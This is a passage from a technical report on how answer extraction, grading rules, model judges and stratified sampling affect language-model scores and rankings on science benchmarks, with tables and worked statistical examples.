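| Wider set of phrases | 14B, 32B, 8B |
| Restatement | 32B, 14B, 8B |

No two of these agree. The rule that takes the last lone capital letter also put 14B first, and the Qwen3 models had unimpressive scores with the required form, even though their developers recommend it. The paper's text ranks R1-Llama-8B above R1-Qwen3-8B under the wider set of phrases, but its tables contradict this, giving R1-Qwen3-8B 77.6% with that rule and R1-Llama-8B at most 64.8% with any rule.

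The team then compared restatement with whichever rule had worked best for each model:

| Model | Best rule (%) | Restatement (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 87.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8 | 85.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8 | 68.8 | 4.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 80.7 | 3.1 |

This comparison favors the rules, because in practice an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which rule suits each model. Even so, Qwen3-32B gains enough to move from a tie for second place to a clear first.

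### Is the expected order evidence of better extraction?

With restatement, the three Qwen3 models rank in order of size. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family, so Jo and colleagues take this as a sign that the new ranking reflects ability and that the earlier order was an artefact of the rules.

This is weak evidence because three models can come in only six orders, and a useless method would produce the expected one about a sixth of the time. In the same paper, the strict-phrase rule found almost no answers on GSM8K, yet the 32B, 14B and 8B models still ranked in order of size, with scores of 3.3%, 2.7% and 1.7%.

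Checking that larger models score higher also doesn't separate good methods from mediocre ones. On MMLU-Pro, four methods (the wider set of phrases, the last lone capital, the toolkit's built-in rule and restatement) all rank the three models by size, but their scores for Qwen3-32B range from 66.8% to 77.0%. Larger models usually score higher, but not always. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, uses three judge models instead of patterns, and in its results Qwen3-14B scores slightly higher than Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond and on a set of 500 mathematics problems. An evaluator who rejected every method that ranked a smaller model higher could never discover that a smaller model was better.

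Option probabilities also rank the models by size on MMLU, at 78.4%, 75.7% and 72.2%. This is a better argument for the size order because the method involves no extraction, but it tests the models without reasoning, and the order with reasoning could be different.

The human check deserves more weight than either argument because it tests the extraction itself. Jo and colleagues hand-labelled the final answer in 300 responses for which a rule and restatement gave different answers. The labels matched restatement far more often than the rule.

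The sample came from Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and R1-Llama-8B, so it leaves out Qwen3-14B, the model that lost first place. It can't reveal errors that both methods share, and the results exclude responses that gave several option letters or no definite answer. A similar check on GSM8K is harder to interpret. Restatement was right in 16.3% of the disagreements and the rule in 6.1%, so it seems neither was right in most of them. There is a good case that restatement extracts answers better than the rules do, but these checks don't establish which Qwen3 model is best.

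### Responses that run out of room

Some responses reach the length limit before the model gives a final answer. In the MMLU runs by Jo and colleagues, this usually happened because the model had begun to repeat itself.

Extraction rules give very different results on these fragments. The wider set of phrases found no answer in 55% of R1-Qwen3-8B's unfinished responses. The last-lone-capital rule found no answer in only 4% of Qwen3-8B's unfinished responses, but it returned a wrong letter for 54% of them. Some of the correct letters it returned were presumably lucky.

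Restatement always gives an answer, even when the original response stopped before reaching a conclusion. In those cases the second call has the model choose an option based on partial work, and it is debatable whether that counts as extraction. This could explain much of the gain in scores. For Qwen3-32B, 2.8% of responses were unfinished and the best rule already got 37% of those right, so they can account for at most 1.8 of the 5.0 points gained. The rest must come from reading finished responses better. Each of the other four models has enough unfinished responses to account for its whole gain.

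A tighter limit makes the problem worse, especially on hard questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues stopped every response at 2,048 tokens. For OLMo-3 32B, an open model, their pattern found no "Final answer:" in 0.3% of responses to a set of school science questions, but in 51% of responses to GPQA. The most likely reason is that harder questions need longer working, though the figures don't separate cut-off responses from complete ones that lacked the phrase. Marking by pattern moved the model up three places on the school questions and down eleven on GPQA.

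Counting a cut-off response as wrong is fair if users will face the same length limit. Otherwise, the score partly measures brevity. In *EuroLLM-22B*, every model could write up to its maximum length, which avoids this problem but takes more computing.

### Losses before and after the answer is found

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues worked out where models lost points, as well as comparing their total scores. They ran 36 open models on 15 tasks: six multiple-choice sets, four reading tests in which the answer is a phrase from a passage, and five sets of mathematics problems with free-form answers. In every prompt, they told the model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer.

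A large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, judged whether each response was correct by comparing it with the reference. Eleven people then labelled 3,212 responses and agreed with the model on 97.5% of them. The total distortion is the gap between the accuracy based on the model's judgments and the pattern-based score. Correct responses in which the pattern found nothing make up the parsing loss. The rest is the matching loss, which arises when the pattern returns some text but the check of that text against the reference gives the wrong result. The matching loss is a net figure because this check can also accept wrong answers.

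Two large models show how different the causes can be:

| Model and task type | Points lost | From parsing | From matching | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Llama-3 70B, multiple choice | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Up 1.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B, open mathematics | 10.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 | Up 2.8 |
| Llama-3 70B, open mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 | Down 13.3 |

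Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote the required phrase on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the pattern failed on 0.1% of its responses, yet the model's score was 27.9 points too low. An evaluator who monitored only extraction failures would have missed this problem. The pattern takes everything after "Final answer:", so a line such as "Final answer: C) nitrogen" would fail an exact comparison with "C". This could be called a matching error, or an extraction error because the rule found the right line but didn't isolate the answer.

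Llama-3 70B had the opposite problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 92% of its responses lacked the phrase, and it lost 73 points. The smaller 8B version omitted the phrase in only 18% of its responses, so a larger model does not always include it more reliably. The average of 30.4 needs some care because it gives the five mathematics sets equal weight, even though two of them have only 30 problems each.

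The paper gives an example of each fault. In one, Llama-3 1B correctly explained what an abbreviation in a passage stood for but never wrote "Final answer:". In the other, Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem and ended with "Final answer:" and a boxed 45. The reference answer was also 45, but the response got no credit because the LaTeX commands around the number made the comparison fail.

The team trained a small model to judge whether a response matches the reference. Using it only where the pattern had found nothing raised the share of multiple-choice responses graded correctly from 88.8% to 90.5%, while using it on every response raised the share to 97.7%. A fallback used only when extraction fails can't correct errors that occur after a successful match, and these were the majority of errors on multiple-choice questions.

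### When the ranking changes

*EuroLLM-22B* includes a smaller comparison that uses human judgment as the standard. An annotator checked three models' responses to 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, or 1,200 responses in all. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Gisserot-Boukhlef is an author of both, but their prompts and rules differ.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B, rule / human (%) | Qwen-3-32B, rule / human (%) | Gemma-3-27B, rule / human (%) |
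|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 89 | 79 / 85 | 80 / 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 / 66 | 59 / 73 | 59 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 / 92 | 59 / 90 | 82 / 93 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42 / 50 | 54 / 62 | 46 / 46 |

The team highlights MMLU, where Gemma scores one point above Qwen by the rule but five points below it by the annotator's marking. A five-point gap on 100 questions could be chance, but on the full benchmark their judge models gave Qwen 84.0% and Gemma 80.4%, which supports the annotator's ranking. The table also shows Gemma ahead of Llama on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by the rule but behind it by human marking. On GSM8K, Gemma's lead shrinks from more than 20 points by the rule to between one and three by human marking.

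The loss depends on the extraction rule as well as the model. On GSM8K, Qwen-3-32B lost 31 points under the rule in *EuroLLM-22B* and more than 60, compared with restatement, under one of the toolkit rules that Jo and colleagues used, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a loss of 0.8. The studies also differed in their prompts and settings, so a loss measured in one can't be used to correct scores in another.

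Pattern matching can also leave rankings mostly unchanged. On GSM8K, 32 of the 36 models in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study moved three places or fewer. Llama-3 70B fell 18 places because it lost 24 points while most models with similar scores lost one or two. The order depends on how unevenly the losses fall and how close together the models' scores are. On the reading tests, Llama-3 70B's score was 18 points too low, but it still rose by more than six places on average because the models around it lost even more. The Gemma models rose about five places on multiple choice with almost no change in their scores. Rankings may therefore be stable among models that format their answers similarly, but adding one model that formats them differently can change the order.

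### Should a badly formatted answer count as wrong?

There is a reasonable case for accepting only answers in the format the prompt states. A model that doesn't follow the format has failed to do what the user asked, and a laboratory that feeds answers into another program can't use a response the program can't read. A fixed rule also takes little compute and gives the same result every time, while a model used as an extractor makes mistakes of its own. When a response contains several answers, a lenient extractor has to choose one, which can reward a model that never gives a single final answer.

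*EuroLLM-22B* argues, by contrast, that formatting belongs in tests of instruction following, and that bold or italic type shouldn't lower a score for knowledge or reasoning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is a useful ability, but want it measured separately from knowledge and reasoning.

The evidence favours separating them, mainly because a strict pattern is a poor test of compliance. Falcon-3 7B followed the instruction in the geometry problem and still got no credit. The three models in the human comparison also scored almost the same on IFEval, a benchmark for following explicit instructions: 82.8% for Llama, 81.9% for Qwen and 80.7% for Gemma. Gemma scored lowest, yet the rule favoured it by more than 20 points on GSM8K, so the rule wasn't measuring a general ability to follow instructions.

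Formatting errors are also easier to fix than scientific ones. A laboratory can often handle a stray box around an answer with a few lines of code, but it can't correct wrong chemistry that way. Evaluators can serve both kinds of reader by reporting accuracy with careful extraction alongside the share of responses that were both correct and in the required format. They have no good reason to penalise a model for not using a format that the prompt didn't request.

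### What to publish

The extraction code should come first, because small details in it can determine a result. The bracketed-letter rule in Jo and colleagues' paper matches only A to D. MMLU-Pro questions can have up to ten options, and all three Qwen3 models scored almost exactly 47% on that benchmark with this rule. If the team ran the rule unchanged, it could never return the right letter when the answer was E or later, which would explain the near-tie. Readers can spot this only because the paper includes the rules.

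Reproducing a benchmark score takes the prompts and length limits as well as the extraction code. Artificial Analysis, a website that ranks models, reports 79.8% for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro. Jo and colleagues got 63.0% using the site's extraction rules, and they suspect that more specific prompts explain part of the difference.

Evaluators should also report the extraction failure rate for each model on each benchmark, since an average over models hides the one for which extraction fails on 92% of responses. They should count cut-off responses separately, because a better extraction pattern can't recover an answer the model never reached. Publishing the raw responses lets other people apply a new extraction rule without paying to run the models again. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues released all of their raw responses, with the labels.

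Finally, someone should read a random sample of responses from each model and compare the extracted answer with what the model concluded. The sample has to include responses where extraction appeared to work, or it would miss a fault like Qwen-3 32B's. It needn't be huge, but even if 100 responses contain no extraction errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the top two models are two percentage points apart, about 150 error-free responses from each would lower that limit to the size of the gap.

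## Judging whether a scientific answer is correct

After extracting the final answer, evaluators need a rule for deciding whether it is equivalent to the reference answer when the two look different. In a history quiz, the differences are mostly in spelling, but comparing scientific answers can require unit conversion, algebra or knowledge of molecular structure. A rule loose enough to allow for all of these will also accept some wrong answers.

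### What counts as the same answer

A number means little until the grader knows its unit. One item in ChemPro, the school-chemistry benchmark from Baranwal and Vyas, asks for the moles of electrons in 2 moles of fluoride ions. The reference answer is 2.0, and a model answered 1.2044 × 10²⁴. These are the same amount, since a mole is 6.022 × 10²³ particles, but the model appears to have counted electrons where the question asked for moles. A grader that compares numbers marks this wrong. One that converts units might mark it right, and an examiner could defend either mark. (Taken literally, neither answer is correct. A fluoride ion has ten electrons, so 2 moles of ions contain 20 moles of them.)

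Rounding is the next difficulty. Someone who takes the atomic mass of chlorine as 35.5 and someone who takes it as 35.45 will get slightly different results from the same correct method, and data with two significant figures support an answer with only two. Evaluators allow for this with a tolerance. For an answer *x* and a reference *y*, it can be absolute or relative:

absolute: |*x* − *y*| ≤ *a*

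relative: |*x* − *y*| ≤ *r* × |*y*|

A relative tolerance suits quantities that range over many powers of ten, such as solubilities. If the reference is zero, though, only an exact zero passes. The allowed error also depends on the scale. A 10% tolerance allows an error of about 30 degrees on 298 K, but only 2.5 degrees when the same temperature is written as 25 °C. On the pH scale, which is logarithmic, 4.4 is within 10% of 4.0 even though the acid concentration is wrong by a factor of 2.5.

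Benchmarks set very different tolerances for numerical answers. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) describes a benchmark that allows 1% by default and up to 5% for some question types, such as crystal density. ChemPro allows 10%. QCBench's basic mode allows one part in a million, so it rejects almost any answer rounded differently from the reference.

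A formula can have many correct forms. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a physics item in which a particle starts from rest at *x* = 10 and accelerates steadily, and the model has to find the equation of its path. The reference answer is *y* = (2/3)*x* − 20/3. The model wrote *x* = (3/2)*y* + 10, which is the same line solved for *x*, but a grader that compares text would wrongly reject it.

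The same molecule can also be written in several ways. Chemists usually present molecules to language models in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol is CCO when written from the carbon end and OCC from the oxygen end, and benzene can be c1ccccc1 or C1=CC=CC=C1. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, can convert each string to a standard form so that they can be compared directly. If the reference specifies one of two mirror-image forms and the model's string doesn't, the standardized strings still differ, and the evaluators have to decide whether the question required that detail.

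Correct answers can also use different names for the same thing. Li and colleagues had their annotators treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and accept everyday, technical and Latin terms in biology if they were accurate.

Other questions have several distinct correct answers. If a question asks for any alcohol with the formula C₄H₁₀O, butan-1-ol is correct and so are three others (ignoring mirror images). A grader with butan-1-ol as its only reference would reject the other three. A better method is to check whether the proposed molecule meets the conditions in the question.

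### Exact and tolerant marks

Baranwal and Vyas mark each numerical item in two ways. Their software reads the number from a field labelled FINAL ANSWER, so formatting matters little to either mark. The exact mark requires *x* = *y*. The tolerant mark requires

|*x* − *y*| ≤ 0.1 × (|*x*| + |*y*|)/2

which accepts anything from about 9.5% below the reference to 10.5% above it. They take the tolerant mark as a measure of conceptual understanding and the exact mark as a measure of computational precision. The exact mark is less harsh than it sounds, because the questions tell the model to give a whole number or round to two decimal places.

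The tolerant mark is too generous for items whose answer is a count. The correct answer to one item is 18, the total number of atoms in one unit each of three chromium compounds. A model that answered 19 would have miscounted but would still get the mark, because 19 is within the tolerance. Counts should have no tolerance, which is a good reason to set tolerances by question type, as the 2024 materials benchmark does.

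The printed solution to the same item reaches the correct total only because two errors cancel. It counts six atoms in CrO₂Cl₂, which has five, and five in CrO₅, which has six. When a question has several answers that share a unit and are of similar size, *QCBench* by design uses their sum as the final answer, so errors can cancel in those items too.

In *QCBench*, the top of the ranking depends on whether marking is strict or tolerant. Under the tolerance-based program, o3 leads Grok-4 by 46.8% to 43.3%. Under the marking that *QCBench* calls strict, Grok-4 leads by 46.1% to 45.7%. That 0.4-point gap is within the stated uncertainty, and o3 leads under strict marking on a balanced subset of 84 questions. It is therefore safer to conclude that o3's 3.5-point lead disappeared than that Grok-4 overtook it.

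Grok-4 scores higher under the strict marking than under the tolerant one. Grok-3 and GPT-oss-20B also score higher, by about three points each, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B score almost three points lower. No model should gain if the two markings differ only in strictness. The strict grader is xVerify, a small language model trained to judge answers, rather than an exact comparison. Some models probably gain because xVerify can recognise a correct answer in a form that the tolerance program can't parse. The two scores therefore differ in how the grader interprets the response as well as in how close the number has to be.

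### Fixed rules and chemistry software

Most fixed rules begin by tidying the text, for example by removing spaces and ignoring capitals. Ignoring capitals is risky in chemistry, where CO is carbon monoxide and Co is cobalt. Rules also accept only the forms of an answer that their writers thought of.

A computer-algebra program can recognize equivalent formulas written in different forms. It can subtract one formula from the other and test whether the result simplifies to zero. If it can't simplify the result, it can substitute the same random numbers for the variables in both formulas and compare the values. However, such programs need cleanly formatted input.

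Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, get round this by combining a lenient reader with a strict checker. Their benchmark has 5,111 questions based on 849 molecules. Some ask for a count, such as the number of rings. Others ask which atoms belong to a feature, or for a molecule that meets certain conditions. The prompt tells the model to put its answer between two tags in JSON, a format that pairs names with values, and warns that the software will read nothing else. In fact the software tries four places in turn:

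1. JSON between the tags.
2. Any other text between the tags, which it splits at commas and line breaks.
3. The last complete JSON object anywhere in the response, after repairing common mistakes.
4. The last unbroken string of text.

It then converts different names for a property into one, so that "number of rings: 3" means the same as "ring_count: 3".

For questions about a given molecule, RDKit computes the correct counts and atom positions from the molecule's structure. The model's answer must match them exactly, though the order of a list doesn't matter. Design questions have no reference molecule, so RDKit computes the features of the molecule the model proposes, and the answer is marked correct if the molecule meets every condition.

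This makes the checker unlikely to accept a wrong answer, although a model can still guess a count correctly. ChemDFM-R-14B, a model trained for chemistry, got 12.9% on the counting questions and 2.8% on those about atom positions, which are much harder to guess. The best of the 38 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with a high reasoning budget, got 46.8% on the counting questions and 42.5% on the position questions, so most of its correct counts were probably not lucky guesses.

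Even with lenient answer extraction, some models fail on format more often than others. Bartmann and colleagues measured how often an output had a valid form, such as a whole number for a count or a readable SMILES string for a molecule. Chemistry-tuned models had lower rates than the general models they came from, by a mean of 18 percentage points and a median of 11. Bartmann and colleagues argue that extraction doesn't explain the low scores, because the top models usually give valid output 80% to 90% of the time and are right far less often. That rules out unreadable output as the main cause, but some extraction errors could remain, because a stray number taken from the end of a response also has a valid form.

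### Trained verifiers and general judges

When evaluators can't judge an answer with rules or software, they use a language model. This may be a trained verifier, often a small model trained on examples of matching and non-matching answers, or a general judge, which is an ordinary model instructed to compare the response with the reference.

In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built SCI-VerifyBench, a test of such graders. They collected over 100,000 responses from eight models and added rewritten answers, such as rearranged formulas, to make the task harder. Five models judged the answers, and the team sent those the models disagreed on most to human experts. At least two experts labelled each answer, and only answers they agreed on were eligible for the final set. The set has 2,500 items, 500 each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. Each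 field has 350 real responses and 150 rewritten answers.

| Grader | Physics (%) | Chemistry (%) | Biology (%) | All five fields (%) | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (general) | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 385 |
| GPT-oss-120B (general) | 67.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 81.2 | 110 |
| Qwen3-235B (general) | 61.0 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 75.6 | 4,601 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 67.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 212 |
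| xVerify-8B (trained) | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 1 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B (trained) | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 491 |

SCI-Verifier-8B is the team's own model, and its training data came from the same process as the test, which probably helped it. It ranked first overall but scored more than seven points below GPT-5 in chemistry, so its overall rank is a poor reason to use it on a chemistry benchmark. Longer reasoning didn't guarantee more accurate judgments. Qwen3-235B wrote thousands of tokens per item and did about as well as xVerify-8B, which writes only one token. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

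These figures say little about how often a grader errs on ordinary responses, because Zheng and colleagues chose items that models found hard to judge. Li and colleagues took a different approach. They gathered 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, had one model (QwQ-32B) answer them all, and had people label the responses. About 45% were correct. The same verifier gets very different results on the two sets:

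| Field | xVerify-8B on VerifyBench (%) | xVerify-8B on SCI-VerifyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.6 | 72.8 |
| Physics | 92.7 | 55.6 |
| Chemistry | 96.4 | 80.8 |
| Biology | 88.0 | 83.6 |

In physics, a grader's accuracy ranges from good to not much better than a coin toss. Accuracy therefore depends on the responses the grader marks, and evaluators can't safely assume that a figure from someone else's test applies to their own.

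Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. *Grader sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader marks correct, and the *grader false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. Li and colleagues report sensitivity, which they call recall. For the xVerify models, it is 94% to 97% in chemistry but only 54% to 65% in mathematics, where these verifiers reject more than a third of the correct answers.

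The false-positive rates follow roughly from the accuracy, the sensitivity and the 45% share of correct responses. The figures below are for graders that saw the full response:

| Grader | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Approximate false-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B (trained) | 91 | 85–89 | 4–7 |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 91 | 94 | 11 |
| General-Verifier (trained) | 79 | 93 | 32 |

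xVerify-9B and Qwen3-14B are equally accurate, but xVerify-9B rejects more correct answers and Qwen3-14B accepts more wrong ones. Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers tend to be strict and general models lenient. One trained verifier, General-Verifier, is an exception and accepts about a third of wrong answers. Li and colleagues suggest grading with a general model first, then running a trained verifier on the answers it accepts. This would let fewer wrong answers through but reject more correct ones, because a correct answer would have to pass both graders.

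### Partial credit

Many scientific problems have several parts, and evaluators have to decide how much credit to give a partly correct answer. *QCBench* splits such a problem into separate items with one answer each, which gives a five-part problem five times the weight of a one-part problem. Bartmann and colleagues give credit only if every part is right. Under that rule, GPT-OSS 120B scores 61.5% when a question has one part and 21.2% when it has five.

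The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing marking can change the order of two models. Suppose that on five-part questions, one model always gets four parts right, and another gets all five right on half the questions and none on the rest. They score 80% and 50% with partial credit, but 0% and 50% with all-or-nothing marking. Which method is fairer depends on the use. A chemist who needs a molecule to meet five conditions can't use one that meets four, but someone who wants to know how well a model reads molecular structures learns more from the partial-credit score.

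All-or-nothing scores are also easy to misread. If the five parts were independent and each as easy as a single question, GPT-OSS 120B would get 0.615⁵, or about 9%, so its actual score of 21.2% looks surprisingly good. Bartmann and colleagues found this pattern in all the top models and conclude that asking several things at once helps models answer each part. That may be true, but some of the excess would appear anyway because the parts concern the same molecule, and a molecule that is easy to read makes all five parts easy.

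Giving credit for the working is harder. Li and colleagues' annotators marked a response wrong if it reached the correct result but then stated a different final answer, though a teacher might have given it most of the marks. Marking the working requires a person or a model that can follow it, usually with a rubric (a list of criteria and the marks for each). Bartmann and colleagues avoid this approach because they think model-based grading adds too much noise.

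### Scores between a floor and a ceiling

Some tasks have no sharp line between right and wrong, such as predicting a property or giving probabilities. A raw error of 0.06 means nothing to most readers. Evaluators can make it meaningful by placing it between two anchors, a floor that a method with no knowledge would reach and a ceiling set by a good published method:

anchored score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

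In NIST's quantum-dot test, for example, a baseline that doesn't use the image could assign a probability of one third to each of the three options. If each image has a single correct label, the baseline's mean squared error would be 0.22. If a published method had an error of 0.02 (an invented figure), a model with an error of 0.06 would score (0.06 − 0.22)/(0.02 − 0.22) = 0.8, or 80% of the way from the baseline to the published method. A model that beats the published method scores above 1, and evaluators shouldn't cap its score at 1, since that would hide the most interesting result.

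The score a model could get by guessing depends on the question format. The baseline in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* picks a random letter on multiple-choice questions, which gives 25% with four options. On numerical questions, it always answers with the average of the correct answers in that topic. If those are 6, 12 and 15, it answers 11 every time, which is always wrong with a 1% tolerance. A raw score of 30% is therefore only slightly better than guessing on four-option questions, but far above the baseline on numerical questions like these.

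Anchoring can't change the order of models on a single task, but it can once the evaluators average over several:

| | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) | Raw average (%) | Anchored average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 25 | 50 | | 0 |
| Ceiling | 95 | 60 | | 1 |
| Model A | 80 | 52 | 66 | 0.49 |
| Model B | 70 | 58 | 64 | 0.72 |

Model B wins because six points on Task 2 cover more than half the distance between the anchors. That is reasonable if the published method is good. If the method is weak or its result is noisy, a narrow range exaggerates small differences. The ceiling should also be measured on the same items the models answer. Baranwal and Vyas compare models with the 97% to 100% that India's top students score in chemistry, and they rightly call this an indirect proxy because those students never took ChemPro.

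### How marking errors change the order

Suppose a model truly answers a share θ of the items correctly, and the grader has sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate α. The grader accepts *s*θ of the responses because they are correct and it recognises them, and α(1 − θ) although they are wrong. The observed score is the sum:

*r* = *s*θ + α(1 − θ) = α + (*s* − α)θ

If *s* and α are the same for every model and *s* is larger than α, the models stay in the correct order, apart from chance, as they did when an extraction rule missed equal shares of two models' correct answers. With *s* = 0.95 and α = 0.10, a true gap of 4 points between two models shrinks to 3.4 points.

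For a reversal, take a grader that never accepts a wrong answer, so α = 0, but more often fails to recognise model A's correct answers, perhaps because A writes its formulas in unusual forms:

| Model | True accuracy θ | Sensitivity *s* | Observed score *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.576 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.594 |

A is four points better than B but scores almost two points lower. It loses first place if its sensitivity is below 0.928. Both sensitivities in the table would seem acceptable in a paper, and reporting only their average, about 0.95, would hide the problem.

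False positives raise the scores of weak models most, because weak models give more wrong answers for the grader to accept. If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers (α = 0.10), a model with a true accuracy of 40% gains six percentage points and one with 80% gains two.

### Correcting for the grader

Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

θ = (*r* − α) / (*s* − α)

Epidemiologists worked out this correction in the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that judge other models. In the example above, the correction gives 0.576/0.90 = 0.64 for A and 0.594/0.99 = 0.60 for B, which restores the true order.

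The correction works only with separate values for each model. If the evaluators used the average sensitivity of 0.945 for both models, they would get 0.610 for A and 0.629 for B, and B would still lead. A shared correction rescales all the scores in the same way, so it cannot fix a ranking that unequal marking has changed.

To estimate *s* and α, people must mark a sample of each model's responses and compare their marks with the grader's. The sample needs to resemble the full set of responses. If it contains mostly easy arithmetic while the benchmark has many rearranged formulas, the estimated sensitivity will be too high. The people marking also need a correct reference answer, because the correction doesn't fix errors caused by a wrong one.

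The correction fails if *s* equals α, because the grader then accepts right and wrong answers equally often and its verdicts carry no information. If *s* and α are close, dividing by their difference magnifies every error. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, when judging answers to a set of questions with images, accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Dividing by the difference of 0.44 more than doubles any error in the observed score.

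Their formula for the variance of the corrected score shows where the uncertainty comes from:

variance ≈ [*r*(1 − *r*)/*M* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/*n*₀] / (*s* − α)²

*M* is the number of responses the grader marks, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses that people have checked. Running the grader on more responses reduces only the first term, so reducing the other two requires more human marking.

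Suppose the grader marks 1,000 responses from each of models A and B, and people check 100 correct ones from each. If the evaluators know that α is zero, the standard error of the corrected difference is about 3.2 points. This is nearly as large as the true gap of 4, so the order of the models remains uncertain even though the correction has removed the bias. With ten times as many responses and human checks, the standard error falls to about 1 point, which is small enough to rank the two models.

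Evaluators could also have people mark a random sample of responses instead of using the grader. Finding 100 correct responses from each model means reading about 320 in total. The human marks on those 320 alone would give a standard error of about 5.4 points, so the grader is worth using here.

Using human labels to correct a model grader's marks takes fewer labels than direct marking only if the grader is very good. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of judge and answering model. The correction saved human labels in only six pairs, even ignoring the cost of running the judge. On the questions with images, it saved none in any pair. These judges weren't given the reference answers, so they had to rely on subject knowledge. A grader given the reference answer should do better.

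High accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether a judge was useful. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. Using Claude Sonnet 5's judgments to correct GPT-5.5's score would take four times as many human labels as having people mark the answers directly.

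## Stratified sampling across topics and sources

*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) counts 93 chemistry, 86 physics and 19 biology questions in GPQA-Diamond. A model's overall score is therefore weighted 47% to chemistry, 43% to physics and 10% to biology, proportions that few people would choose for measuring general ability in science.

Every overall score is an average over some mix of problems. The *target mix* is the set of weights the strata should have, given what the score is meant to describe. The pool's actual mix often reflects which questions were easy to collect. About 76% of the questions in KMMLU, a Korean counterpart of MMLU, are in science and technology, according to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), while more than half of the English MMLU is humanities and social science. Comparing a model's scores on the two therefore compares subjects as well as languages.

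A laboratory could take its target mix from a log of its staff's questions, and a university could use a syllabus. There is no obvious source for general use. Chatbot Arena collects prompts from people who use its website, and MixEval is meant to match what people ask in real life. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of Chatbot Arena and more than half of MixEval.

### How the mix can decide the winner

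Suppose a chemistry benchmark has two strata, numerical problems and questions about molecular structure, and two models score as follows:

| | Numerical (%) | Structure (%) | Weighted 70/30 (%) | Weighted equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 68 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 67 | 65 |

The two models tie when numerical problems have exactly two-thirds of the weight, so a laboratory whose questions are 70% numerical should slightly prefer A, while one that asks equal numbers of each type should prefer B. Changing the weights can reverse the order only because each model leads in one stratum; a model that led in both would rank first under any target mix.

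The weights don't have to match the numbers of items drawn. If the evaluators draw 100 items from each stratum, A answers 120 of the 200 correctly and B answers 130, so the raw averages are 60% and 65%. To get the 70/30 result from the same responses, they compute

score = sum over strata of *W* × *p*

where *W* is a stratum's weight in the target mix and *p* is the model's accuracy on the items drawn from it. That gives 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 for A and 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 = 67 for B. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, keep the two choices apart in the same way. Their weights describe the population, and they treat the number of items from each stratum as a free parameter.

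The weighted score is right on average over repeated draws if evaluators draw at random within each stratum and take at least one item from each, no matter how they divide the sample among the strata. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove this for samples from a fixed pool. The division does affect how far off the score from a single draw is likely to be.

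### Dividing the sample between strata

With *n* items from a stratum in which a model's marks have standard deviation σ, the variance of the weighted score is

variance = sum over strata of *W*² × σ² / *n*

For items marked right or wrong, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*). If the evaluators care only about the items in the existing pool, they multiply each term by the share of the stratum they didn't draw, so the variance of the estimate is zero once they have drawn every item.

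Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the sample equal to its weight. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of items, which suits evaluators who want to report each topic separately. Neyman allocation, which goes back to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance of the estimate for a fixed number of items. Each stratum's share is proportional to its size times its standard deviation (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). If the target mix differs from the pool, the stratum's target weight replaces its size.

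For model A, with 200 items and 70/30 weights, the options compare like this:

| Method | Numerical items | Structure items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
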